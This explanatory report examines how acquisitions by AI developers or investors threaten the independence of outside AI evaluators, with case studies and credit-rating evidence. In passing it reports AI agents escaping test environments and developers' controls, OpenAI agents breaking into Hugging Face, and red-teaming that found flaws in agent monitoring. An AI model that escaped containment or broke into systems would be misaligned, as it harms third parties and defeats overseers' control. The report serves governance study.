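# Safeguards for the independence of AI evaluators after a developer or investor acquires them

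## What outside AI evaluators do and what a purchase changes

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the companies that build AI models. It tests those models or examines how their developers manage risk. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, businesses use them to choose which model to buy, and governments use them to write or enforce rules. Most evaluators are small. Developers, investors and service firms can buy them, take shares in them or hire away their staff, and the new owner may then gain or lose from what the evaluator finds. Contract terms, barriers between the two organisations, governance arrangements, ownership limits and disclosure duties can protect the evaluator's independence after such a deal, though none of them removes every conflict of interest. There are few cases in AI so far, and much of the evidence comes from older businesses that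 faced the same problem, such as financial auditing and credit rating.

### The work and the people who rely on it

In a capability test, the evaluator gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, often to learn whether the model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. If the model proves very capable in such an area, the developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public and then test it again before deciding on release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outsiders also check the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an outside assessor can rerun those tests and may find a coding error, a biased scoring method or a result that changes when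 a prompt is slightly reworded.

Red-teaming means attacking safeguards with techniques that a malicious user might try. The target can be a model or the systems around it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

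Audits look at the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would examine information security, the internal use of AI and how the company makes safety decisions. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get even more access. They work inside the developer, usually in its offices, and have nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer.

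Other evaluators sell comparisons of models. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, publishes leaderboards that rank models on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It also offers testing software that lets customers build coding benchmarks from their own code. Its chief executive writes in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals results in their model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and that some of the largest corporate users of AI use the results to choose models. The claim comes from a funding announcement, but anyone can check the public model cards.

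Governments rely on private evaluators too. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, governments would otherwise have to build costly testing operations of their own. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Brundage and colleagues say investors and insurers also need a reliable check on developers' claims, and some statutes now require one.

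All these readers accept much of an evaluation without checking it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. An evaluator therefore makes many choices, such as which tasks to use, how much effort to spend drawing out a model's abilities, and how to word a borderline result. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct these choices, so a slight bias in them would be hard to see.

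### What an evaluator holds

Evaluators collect information that the tested company's competitors would want. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its first Frontier Risk Report, and to nonpublic information such as how each company used its models internally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know the model's capabilities, its developer and the timing of the evaluation, and they discuss the model only by codename.

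An evaluator's findings are sensitive. A list of weaknesses in a developer's monitoring system is useful to attackers and, to a lesser extent, to a rival that wants to know how far behind the developer's security is. Drafts and unpublished results also reveal when a model may be released and how good it is.

Held-out test sets are questions or tasks that the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Once test items leak into training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on those questions. Vals bases its scores on privately held sets for this reason, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, in the words of Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If the developer under test bought the evaluator, it would own the test items that had been kept from it.

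### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence has two parts, independence in fact and independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact when no interest or pressure distorts its methods, its findings or its decision to publish. It is independent in appearance when it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt its independence in fact. An evaluator can have either without the other, and an acquisition can damage the appearance of independence as soon as it is announced, before the buyer has influenced any results.

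Even a personal tie can raise doubts about an evaluator's independence, as happened with METR's investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, and Curi reports no sign that the tie altered the findings. Some White House officials and AI executives nonetheless regard the existing safety groups as too close to the leading developers. People in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former developer staff are well suited to the work.

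Ownership is one of several sources of dependence, and fees are the most discussed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe assessors that rely on repeat contracts from a single AI company, and cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. They also mention assessors who hold shares in a developer or hope to work there.

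Access to models creates dependence even when no money changes hands. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large quantities of free tokens (model usage that would otherwise cost money) from the companies it assesses. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, lists free model access among the incentives that METR is "definitely not immune from". Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independence as requiring freedom to judge and report, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to carry on over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data and model access behind them never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and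 the researchers coded it themselves from documents, but the mechanism does not depend on geography, because any provider that can withdraw access at will can influence an evaluator without owning any of it.

A controlling owner can appoint an evaluator's directors, dismiss its chief executive, set its budget and decide which projects it drops. A customer can stop paying and a developer can cut off access, but neither has these powers. The owner can also influence the work the evaluator does for everyone else. An evaluator that depends too much on one customer can look for others, but new customers don't reduce a majority shareholder's control.

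### The market in late 2026

Demand for outside evaluation rose sharply in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

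CNBC (2026) noted that neither the pledges nor the accord settled who pays the evaluators, what they may see or whom they report to. Anthropic has begun by embedding staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It pays for their work directly, though it says pooled or government money should replace this arrangement in the long term. It is also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published the results on October 22, according to its *Updates*.

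Outside evaluators are far smaller than the companies they examine. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, lists a grant of about $22.7 million in October on its *Support us* page. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars each and employ thousands of people. Buying a company like Vals would be a minor expense for any of them, so cost alone will not prevent such a purchase.

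### The forms a deal can take

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires the whole company, including its contracts, data, test sets and the right to choose its management. The evaluator may keep its name and office, but it is then independent only to the extent that the buyer has bound itself to respect that independence.

A minority stake is a shareholding below half. It may still bring a board seat, regular access to the company's figures or a veto over major decisions, so the percentage is a poor guide to an investor's influence without the shareholders' agreement. Vals sold shares for $40 million at a $400 million valuation, so the investors in that round together bought about a tenth of the company. The venture capital firm a16z led the round and announced its stake in *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

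In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses the evaluator's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The company keeps its owners and contracts but may have nobody left who can do the work. Contracts often give customers rights on a change of control, which is when the power to direct a company passes to someone else. But each contract has its own definition of a change of control, and a licence-and-hire deal may fall outside it. Such deals can also affect nonprofits. METR has no shares to sell, but a developer could still make offers to its researchers.

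An investor's neutrality as the owner of an evaluator depends largely on what else it owns, though it looks more neutral than a developer because it builds no models. A fund with a large stake in one developer gains when that developer's models do well in the evaluator's rankings, and a fund with stakes in several developers may prefer that evaluations not alarm anyone.

A service firm, such as a consultancy, that resells a developer's models or earns fees for installing them has reason to want clients to trust those models. If the firm buys an evaluator, a rule that only forbids developers from owning evaluators would not address this conflict of interest.

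### Five things a deal can change

An evaluator's incentives change when its owner has something to gain from a result. If one of the five developers that cite Vals in their model cards bought the company, each new ranking would affect the owner's sales, and the staff who produce it would know this without being told. This is impaired objectivity, a conflict in which an organisation's own interests could bias its judgement. The conflict exists whatever information the organisation holds, so barriers to information do little against it. The safeguards aimed at it are boards, trusts and special shares that prevent the owner from making decisions about findings, and legal limits on who may own an evaluator. Disclosing the ownership at least allows readers to discount the result.

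Even an owner that doesn't want to influence an evaluator's findings could benefit from reading its files. If one of the four developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report controlled the evaluator, it could learn the capabilities and weak points of the other three. Firewalls address this danger. They are rules and technical barriers that keep information, staff or instructions from passing between an evaluator and its owner.

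Staff matter more in this field than budgets suggest. OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation drew on two METR employees and a contractor, according to CNBC, so a buyer could remove much of an evaluator's ability to do such work by hiring a handful of people. People also take what they know to their next employer, and an evaluator who expects to join a developer may go easier on it. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a set time during which a person or firm may not move between evaluating a company and working for it. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply to moves in both directions.

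A purchase can end an evaluator's access to other developers' models, even if the buyer doesn't intend it. Developers mostly choose which outsiders may test their unreleased models, and a developer that has shown its models to an evaluator has good reason to stop when a competitor buys that evaluator. A termination right, which lets a party end a contract early when a stated event occurs, protects the developer that leaves but reduces the evaluator's coverage. An evaluator that can test only its owner's models can no longer compare them with anyone else's. A credible firewall may help preserve coverage by persuading rivals to stay.

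A purchase can also interrupt the evaluator's work, and evaluation loses much of its value if it stops. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from the summer of 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, so readers can follow how the company's reasoning about risk has developed. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes in AI systems can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A new owner might move the same team to internal testing, stop publishing or close a leaderboard that embarrasses it, without falsifying anything. Customers can guard against this with contracts that require the evaluator to finish work in progress and hand over data after a change of control. Founders can use special shares that carry a veto over changes to the evaluator's mission.

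## The deals so far and what was promised

In most of the deals so far, the companies published little more than an announcement. Meta's investment in Scale AI has the fullest public record because Scale's customers included Meta's competitors, whose reactions were reported within days.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI mainly sells labelled data that developers use to train AI models. Its research arm, launched in 2023 as the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), tests models. Scale AI says that by early 2025 the lab had built tests of knowledge that could be misused in biology and cybersecurity, a stress test for AI systems that browse the web, and Humanity's Last Exam, a reasoning benchmark created with the Center for AI Safety.

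The Department of Commerce's US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator in February 2025. The institute and SEAL were to write the tests together. A developer of any size could bring its model to Scale, have it tested once, and decide whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had covered only large AI companies, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The Department of Defense had also given Scale a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test the department's language models.

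Four months after the institute's announcement, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, puts the sum at $14.35 billion and the company's valuation at more than $29 billion. Scale distributed the money to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity. The two companies also agreed to expand their commercial relationship, which made Meta a bigger customer as well as a shareholder.

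Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and RTÉ reported that Meta did not plan to take a board seat. Meta therefore had no formal power to choose Scale's directors or outvote the other owners. But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's "superintelligence" project and was to remain a director of Scale, which would put a Meta employee on its board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive, and only a small number of the roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow Wang.

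Axios compared Meta's deal with two licence-and-hire deals, Microsoft's with Inflection AI and Google's with Character.AI. Meta also took a non-voting 49% stake. Whether that stake counts as a change of control depends on the wording of each customer's contract.

On June 18, Scale answered questions about its independence in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). It promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and would be subject to the same protections and restrictions as any other customer. Scale also said that Wang would have no part in daily management or in work for customers, and that its conflict-of-interest rules would require directors to recuse themselves from discussions and decisions where they had a conflict. Two weeks later, Droege said in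 Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had "no preferential access".

These promises about information amount to a firewall, with a recusal rule for the one director who worked for the investor. Lennon and Levinson did not explain who decides when Wang must recuse himself, or how a customer could check that he had. They said that as a director he owed a duty to Scale's investors, among others, and those investors now included Meta. They also cited security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects its data but do not settle whether a director with two employers has a conflict of interest.

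In their post, Lennon and Levinson gave developers that bought data from Scale some assurance that Meta would not see their files. They did not mention SEAL, the leaderboards or the agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and they did not explain who controlled the method or the decision to publish when Scale ranked a Meta model.

Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling away as customers before Scale published these promises, according to *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI at first said it would stay. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris, "We don’t want to ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen." Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025).

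It is hard to tell how much of this the deal caused. OpenAI's spokesperson told Metz that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. The deal may only have made public a departure already under way. Google's reported plan to leave fits the lost-trust explanation better, though the report relies on unnamed sources. Because the written promises came after the first reports of departures, the episode cannot show whether a firewall announced on the day of the deal would have kept any customers.

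The customers in these reports were buying training data, which also limits the comparison with evaluation. The risk to them was similar, though, because a supplier of training data learns what a developer is working on, and an evaluator may learn even more from an unreleased model. Scale's customers could protect themselves by moving their orders to competitors such as Mercor, but members of the public who read a leaderboard have no contract with the evaluator and can't protect themselves that way.

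Scale continued its evaluation work. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The contributors were unpaid but got free access to models that normally cost money. Scale later gave awards to the models that placed highest across its leaderboards. In March 2026 it made SEAL's work part of a larger research group, Scale Labs, which *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presented as an extension of SEAL. Scale Labs was still publishing benchmarks in October 2026, including one on how models respond to people in distress.

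Scale kept its evaluation lab and leaderboards running after a large investment from a developer, but that doesn't show that the rankings were free of influence. In SEAL Showdown, users choose the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which, so Scale's staff have little room to favour a model in any single comparison. They still decide which models take part and how to turn votes into a ranking. For the awards, Scale also chose which leaderboards counted towards each category.

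The government agreement was more exposed to the deal than the leaderboards were, because it depended on developers choosing to bring their models to Scale, and Meta's competitors now had a reason not to. In its June 2025 promises, Scale did not say whether the tests would go ahead or whether the institute had asked for any new protection. Liu described Scale Labs as working with governments and national research institutes, but to help them adopt AI.

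### Promptfoo and OpenAI

Promptfoo makes software that companies use to attack their own AI applications and find weaknesses before attackers do. The program sends the application messages like those a user or an attacker would send. When an attack works, the program records it, analyses why it worked and tries a more refined version. Ian Webster wrote the first version of the software in his spare time while he led a language-model team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. By March 2026 Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised about $23.4 million. Its founders claimed that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, and its website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among the users.

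Customers run the tests themselves, so an owner would influence the results through the software rather than by softening a verdict. The owner could decide which attacks the program includes, how strictly it defines a failure, and how soon it supports a competitor's new model. A customer comparing two developers' models might never notice that the tool had become better at finding faults in one of them.

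On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying all of Promptfoo, but did not disclose the price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform for businesses to run AI agents, which it had launched a month earlier. Frontier customers would then test OpenAI's agents with a tool that OpenAI owned. Such tests are useful for finding bugs, but customers could no longer treat the results as an outside check.

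The parties made three promises. OpenAI said the tool would stay open source under its current licence and that existing customers would keep their support. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that Promptfoo would continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". This third promise matters most to anyone who uses the tool on other developers' models. In its own announcement, OpenAI committed to keep building the open-source project but said nothing about competitors' models. Webster and D'Angelo were about to become OpenAI employees, and OpenAI could set other priorities for them.

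An open-source licence gives everyone the right to use, change and share the code. If OpenAI neglected the project or stopped supporting a competitor's model, outside developers could copy the latest version and develop it themselves (a "fork"). The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors to the project, so people outside the company know the code. A new owner cannot easily remove this protection, because users already have copies of the published versions. Few of the other promises in these deals are as easy for outsiders to enforce.

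The open-source licence leaves OpenAI free to decide which improvements its staff work on, which outside contributions they accept and which features appear only in Frontier. A fork would need its own maintainers, and red-teaming software goes out of date quickly as models change and attackers find new methods. The licence also doesn't cover the separate enterprise platform that Promptfoo sold to large companies. To check whether OpenAI is keeping its word, users could compare how long the tool takes to support new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

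Confidentiality got less attention than it had in the Scale deal. A company that tests its application with the enterprise platform creates a record of the application's weaknesses, and the application may run on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. Neither OpenAI nor the founders described any safeguard that would keep those records from the rest of OpenAI, though the customer contracts may contain one.

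Promptfoo's team moved to OpenAI and was to keep serving its customers. Scale's losses were visible because large customers ended their contracts. A similar loss of trust in Promptfoo would be harder to see, because developers who distrust an open-source tool can stop downloading new versions.

### Faculty, Accenture and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, a company owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, including Anthropic's models.

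Faculty's staff will test and red-team models, check their safeguards and conduct alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They will be able to observe models during training and follow the decisions behind them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

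Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. These sums are expected investments, not fees, and the companies have not disclosed how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying Accenture directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a pooled system, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could punish an evaluator for a harsh report by withholding its fee. Anthropic had proposed such a system in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is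 funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that no pooled or government source yet exists. Anthropic's openness helps readers judge the arrangement, but it doesn't remove the incentive that direct payment creates.

Anthropic and Accenture have commercial ties that go well beyond the evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models, some of whom would install Claude in clients' systems. TechInformed reported that Accenture would also give Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to tens of thousands of its developers, which Anthropic called its largest deployment of the tool. The two companies also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products around Claude, according to a press release republished by CIMdata.

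A damaging report from Faculty could therefore make it harder for another part of Accenture to sell Claude. This is a clear case of impaired objectivity, and it would remain even if a nonprofit or a government paid for the evaluation. Accenture is also one of the consultancies that OpenAI enlisted to sell its Frontier platform to businesses. Accenture's ties to both developers weaken any reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it still has an interest in clients believing that AI agents are safe to install.

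Anthropic treats Accenture's client work as a qualification because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. An evaluator that has seen AI agents fail inside companies may indeed think of tests that a research group would miss. Accenture also has many other sources of income, so it could more easily afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees than a small evaluator could. But neither advantage depends on Accenture selling Claude, and a firm that installed only other developers' models could offer much the same experience.

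On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Faculty meets the condition on ownership. It does not meet the condition on other business if its parent company's dealings count. If such dealings did not count, an evaluator could avoid almost any rule of this kind. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's payments depend on Faculty's findings, but the contract is not public.

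The published safeguards are modest. Anthropic disclosed that it is paying, and the partnership is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture may evaluate other developers and that Anthropic promised to name further evaluators within weeks. A second evaluator with the same access might catch problems that Faculty plays down. The press accounts describe no barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the Accenture staff who sell Claude, and no rule on who at Accenture may see a report before its release.

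Even if METR also embedded staff at Anthropic at its own expense, with no fee or sales relationship, some critics would object. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

After signing the White House accord, OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training to find faults and check alignment. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

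Goodfire is partly a contractor helping to improve the product. If OpenAI changes a model on Goodfire's advice and Goodfire later assesses that model, it would partly be judging its own work. METR will be less involved in the model's design, since its task is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

Goodfire's ownership may raise a separate problem, because Anthropic reportedly invested in the company in 2025. If Anthropic still holds shares, it part-owns a company that works inside the training runs of a competitor, OpenAI. A small stake might give Anthropic no information. How much the stake matters depends on its size, any information rights attached to it, and what OpenAI knew when it chose Goodfire. ITPro's account of the agreement covers the access and the intended readers but not Goodfire's shareholders. Even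 if an investor announces a stake publicly, readers of the assessment may not know about it unless the assessor discloses it in the report.

### Haize Labs, Humanloop and Hugging Face

Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024. It worked with leading AI developers on red-teaming and safeguards, sold evaluation and monitoring software to large companies, and helped small businesses for free. Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, bought Haize Labs in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Beacon owns 45 software companies with customers "from campgrounds to construction companies" (Dina, 2026, *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*).

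Beacon does not compete with the leading developers, so it has little obvious reason to distort an evaluation of their models. But the deal leaves outsiders with one fewer independent team to call on. Haize's team became Beacon's applied AI research group, and Tang now leads the development of an AI system for the companies Beacon owns. A rule that kept developers from buying evaluators would have allowed this deal. Only a commitment to continue outside work, in Haize's contracts or in the terms of the sale, could have kept the team available to outsiders.

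Anthropic's hiring of the team behind Humanloop in 2025 had a similar effect on companies that used Humanloop's software to test and monitor applications built on language models. When a developer hires the people who maintain such a product, customers may have to find another tool even if nobody has looked at their data or changed a result.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, affects a platform where others publish their evaluations. Hugging Face hosts leaderboards, models and datasets, while Nvidia sells the chips that developers use and releases its own models. Nvidia promised to keep the platform open, which lets outsiders continue to post results, but the owner can still influence which leaderboards get prominence, computing power and technical support.

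### Safeguards by form of deal

The table covers the cases with the most detailed public record. Most of the contracts are private, so a deal with a gap in the last column may still have a safeguard that the parties have not announced in the sources discussed here.

| Evaluator | Form of deal | Safeguards the parties made public | No public safeguard found for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake and hired the chief executive (June 2025) | No Meta access to internal systems or customers' confidential data; recusal rules for directors | Control over rankings and their publication; the government testing agreement |
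| Promptfoo | OpenAI bought the whole company (announced March 2026) | Current open-source licence; continued support for existing customers and for other developers' models | Customers' test records; priorities of the maintainers |
| Faculty | Anthropic pays a business whose parent, Accenture, sells Anthropic's models (September 2026) | Disclosure of who pays; no exclusivity on either side | Separation of evaluators from sales staff; control over reports |
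| Goodfire | OpenAI gave access to a company in which Anthropic reportedly invested (2026) | A commitment to publish findings | Information passing to shareholders; later review of its own advice |
| Haize Labs | Beacon, a software holding company, bought the whole company (September 2026) | None | Continued evaluation work for outside developers |

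## Whether an owner changes an evaluator's findings

Meta would benefit if Scale AI ranked Meta's models highly, and Accenture would benefit if Faculty gave Anthropic good reports, but these interests do not prove that any finding has changed. Measuring an owner's effect requires an estimate of what the evaluator would have concluded without that owner. Economists have made such estimates for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Two or three agencies often rate the same bond, so researchers can compare their ratings.

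### Moody's before and after its listing

Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company, owned Moody's from 1962 until October 2000, when it spun Moody's off as a publicly traded company. Former employees later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that managers began to put revenue ahead of accuracy after the spin-off. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, tested this allegation by comparing Moody's with its closest competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P).

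Moody's and S&P both grade bonds on a 21-step scale, and each step is called a notch. The researchers turned the grades into numbers, with 1 for the safest bonds. For every new corporate bond in their sample, they subtracted Moody's number from S&P's, so a positive result means Moody's gave the better rating. They compared the average for 1995 to 1999 with the average for 2001 to 2005.

Moody's ratings alone would not distinguish a change in its standards from a change in the economy or in the kinds of companies borrowing. S&P rated the same bonds in the same years, so those other changes should have affected its grades too, and subtracting the change in S&P's grades from the change in Moody's largely removes their effect. S&P's own ownership did not change, because it had belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill since 1966. This method is called difference-in-differences, because it measures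 how the difference between two groups changes over time.

The working version of the paper, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), covers 8,505 bonds from 901 companies. Before Moody's went public, it rated bonds an average of 0.302 notches lower than S&P did. Afterwards it rated them 0.286 notches higher, a shift of 0.588 notches. The estimated shift rose to 0.851 notches when the researchers adjusted for features of the bonds and borrowers. When they examined each agency separately, they found that Moody's had become significantly more generous and S&P had not. They calculated that a shift of 0.588 notches corresponded to about $260,000 less interest a year on a typical $200 million bond.

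Moody's shift toward higher ratings was larger for companies that issued many bonds and so brought in more fees. Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that the higher ratings went with fewer defaults, as they would if Moody's had simply become a better judge of risk.

The study covers one event at one agency, so another change at Moody's around 2000 could explain part of the result. Dun & Bradstreet was splitting off several of its businesses at the time, which makes it less likely that a change in the rating business prompted the listing. Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive in 2005, told the commission that he had not seen "any particular difference in culture". The study also measures only how generous Moody's was relative to S&P, so it would miss any lowering of standards that the two agencies shared. Former S&P staff described similar pressure to win business.

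Moody's new shareholders wanted its profits to grow, but most had no stake in how it rated any particular bond. By 2007, about 80% of its revenue came from the companies it rated. The researchers suggest that managers concentrated on revenue because it is easy to measure, while the accuracy of a rating may take years to show. An AI evaluator that takes venture capital and earns its fees from developers could face the same pressure even if no developer owns a share in it. The comparison is weaker for an evaluator that relies on grants or sells mainly to businesses choosing between models.

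### Companies that share an owner with the rating agency

From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company then run by Warren Buffett, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. In *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017) examined whether Moody's treated those companies better than other rating agencies did. These holdings resemble those of an investor that owns parts of both an AI evaluator and a developer.

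The most detailed figures come from a draft paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015). Of the 9,550 new bonds it covers, 927 came from companies that were significant holdings of Berkshire Hathaway or Davis Selected Advisors, both shareholders in Moody's. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated these bonds 0.467 notches more favourably than other bonds, after adjustment for the borrower, the bond, the industry and the date. The advantage was larger for Berkshire's companies than for those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's. The draft reports no advantage for companies linked to large shareholders who had held their Moody's shares for less than three years.

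Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's had not favoured the same companies before 2000, when Berkshire and Davis did not yet hold these stakes in Moody's. They made this comparison because Berkshire chooses sound companies, and Moody's may have recognised their quality sooner than S&P did. The result also held when they used Fitch, the third-largest agency, as the control, so unusual strictness at S&P is unlikely to explain it. They could not check the ratings against actual defaults, because none of the new bonds from the linked companies defaulted within two years. Estimates of default risk from company accounts and share prices did not suggest that Moody's knew something its competitors did not.

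Moody's also took longer to downgrade bonds from the linked companies. Among 398 cases in which both agencies lowered a bond from the same old grade to the same new one, Moody's downgraded these companies' bonds about 71 days later than S&P did. Comparing only the final grades would not show this delay.

Moody's told the Financial Times that shared ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it kept its analysts separate from its commercial staff. According to Emory Business, Rajgopal said the study did not prove that analysts had deliberately adjusted ratings, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". Fortune's *Buffett still smarting from downgrade* (2010) reported that Buffett told the crisis commission he was not in a position to evaluate Moody's internal controls. Moody's had also taken away Berkshire's triple-A rating. That downgrade is evidence against the idea that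 Moody's simply obeyed its largest shareholder, but one case cannot outweigh a pattern across hundreds of bonds.

The pattern could have arisen without anyone giving an order. Large investors in the United States must publish their holdings, so analysts could know which borrowers their firm's owners had invested in. If analysts responded to that knowledge, a ban on shareholder instructions would not have stopped them.

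The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint, compares Berkshire's companies with an artificial benchmark built from other companies. Its estimate peaks at nearly two notches in 2005 and then fades. That peak is several times the ten-year average in the 2015 draft, although the two are not directly comparable. The evidence from S&P is more limited because its parent, McGraw-Hill, had only one long-term large shareholder, Goldman Sachs, and only for three quarters. Kedia and colleagues called the favourable treatment of Goldman's companies significant in the 2015 draft, but reported "some weak evidence" of it in the published version.

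### Raters that changed hands

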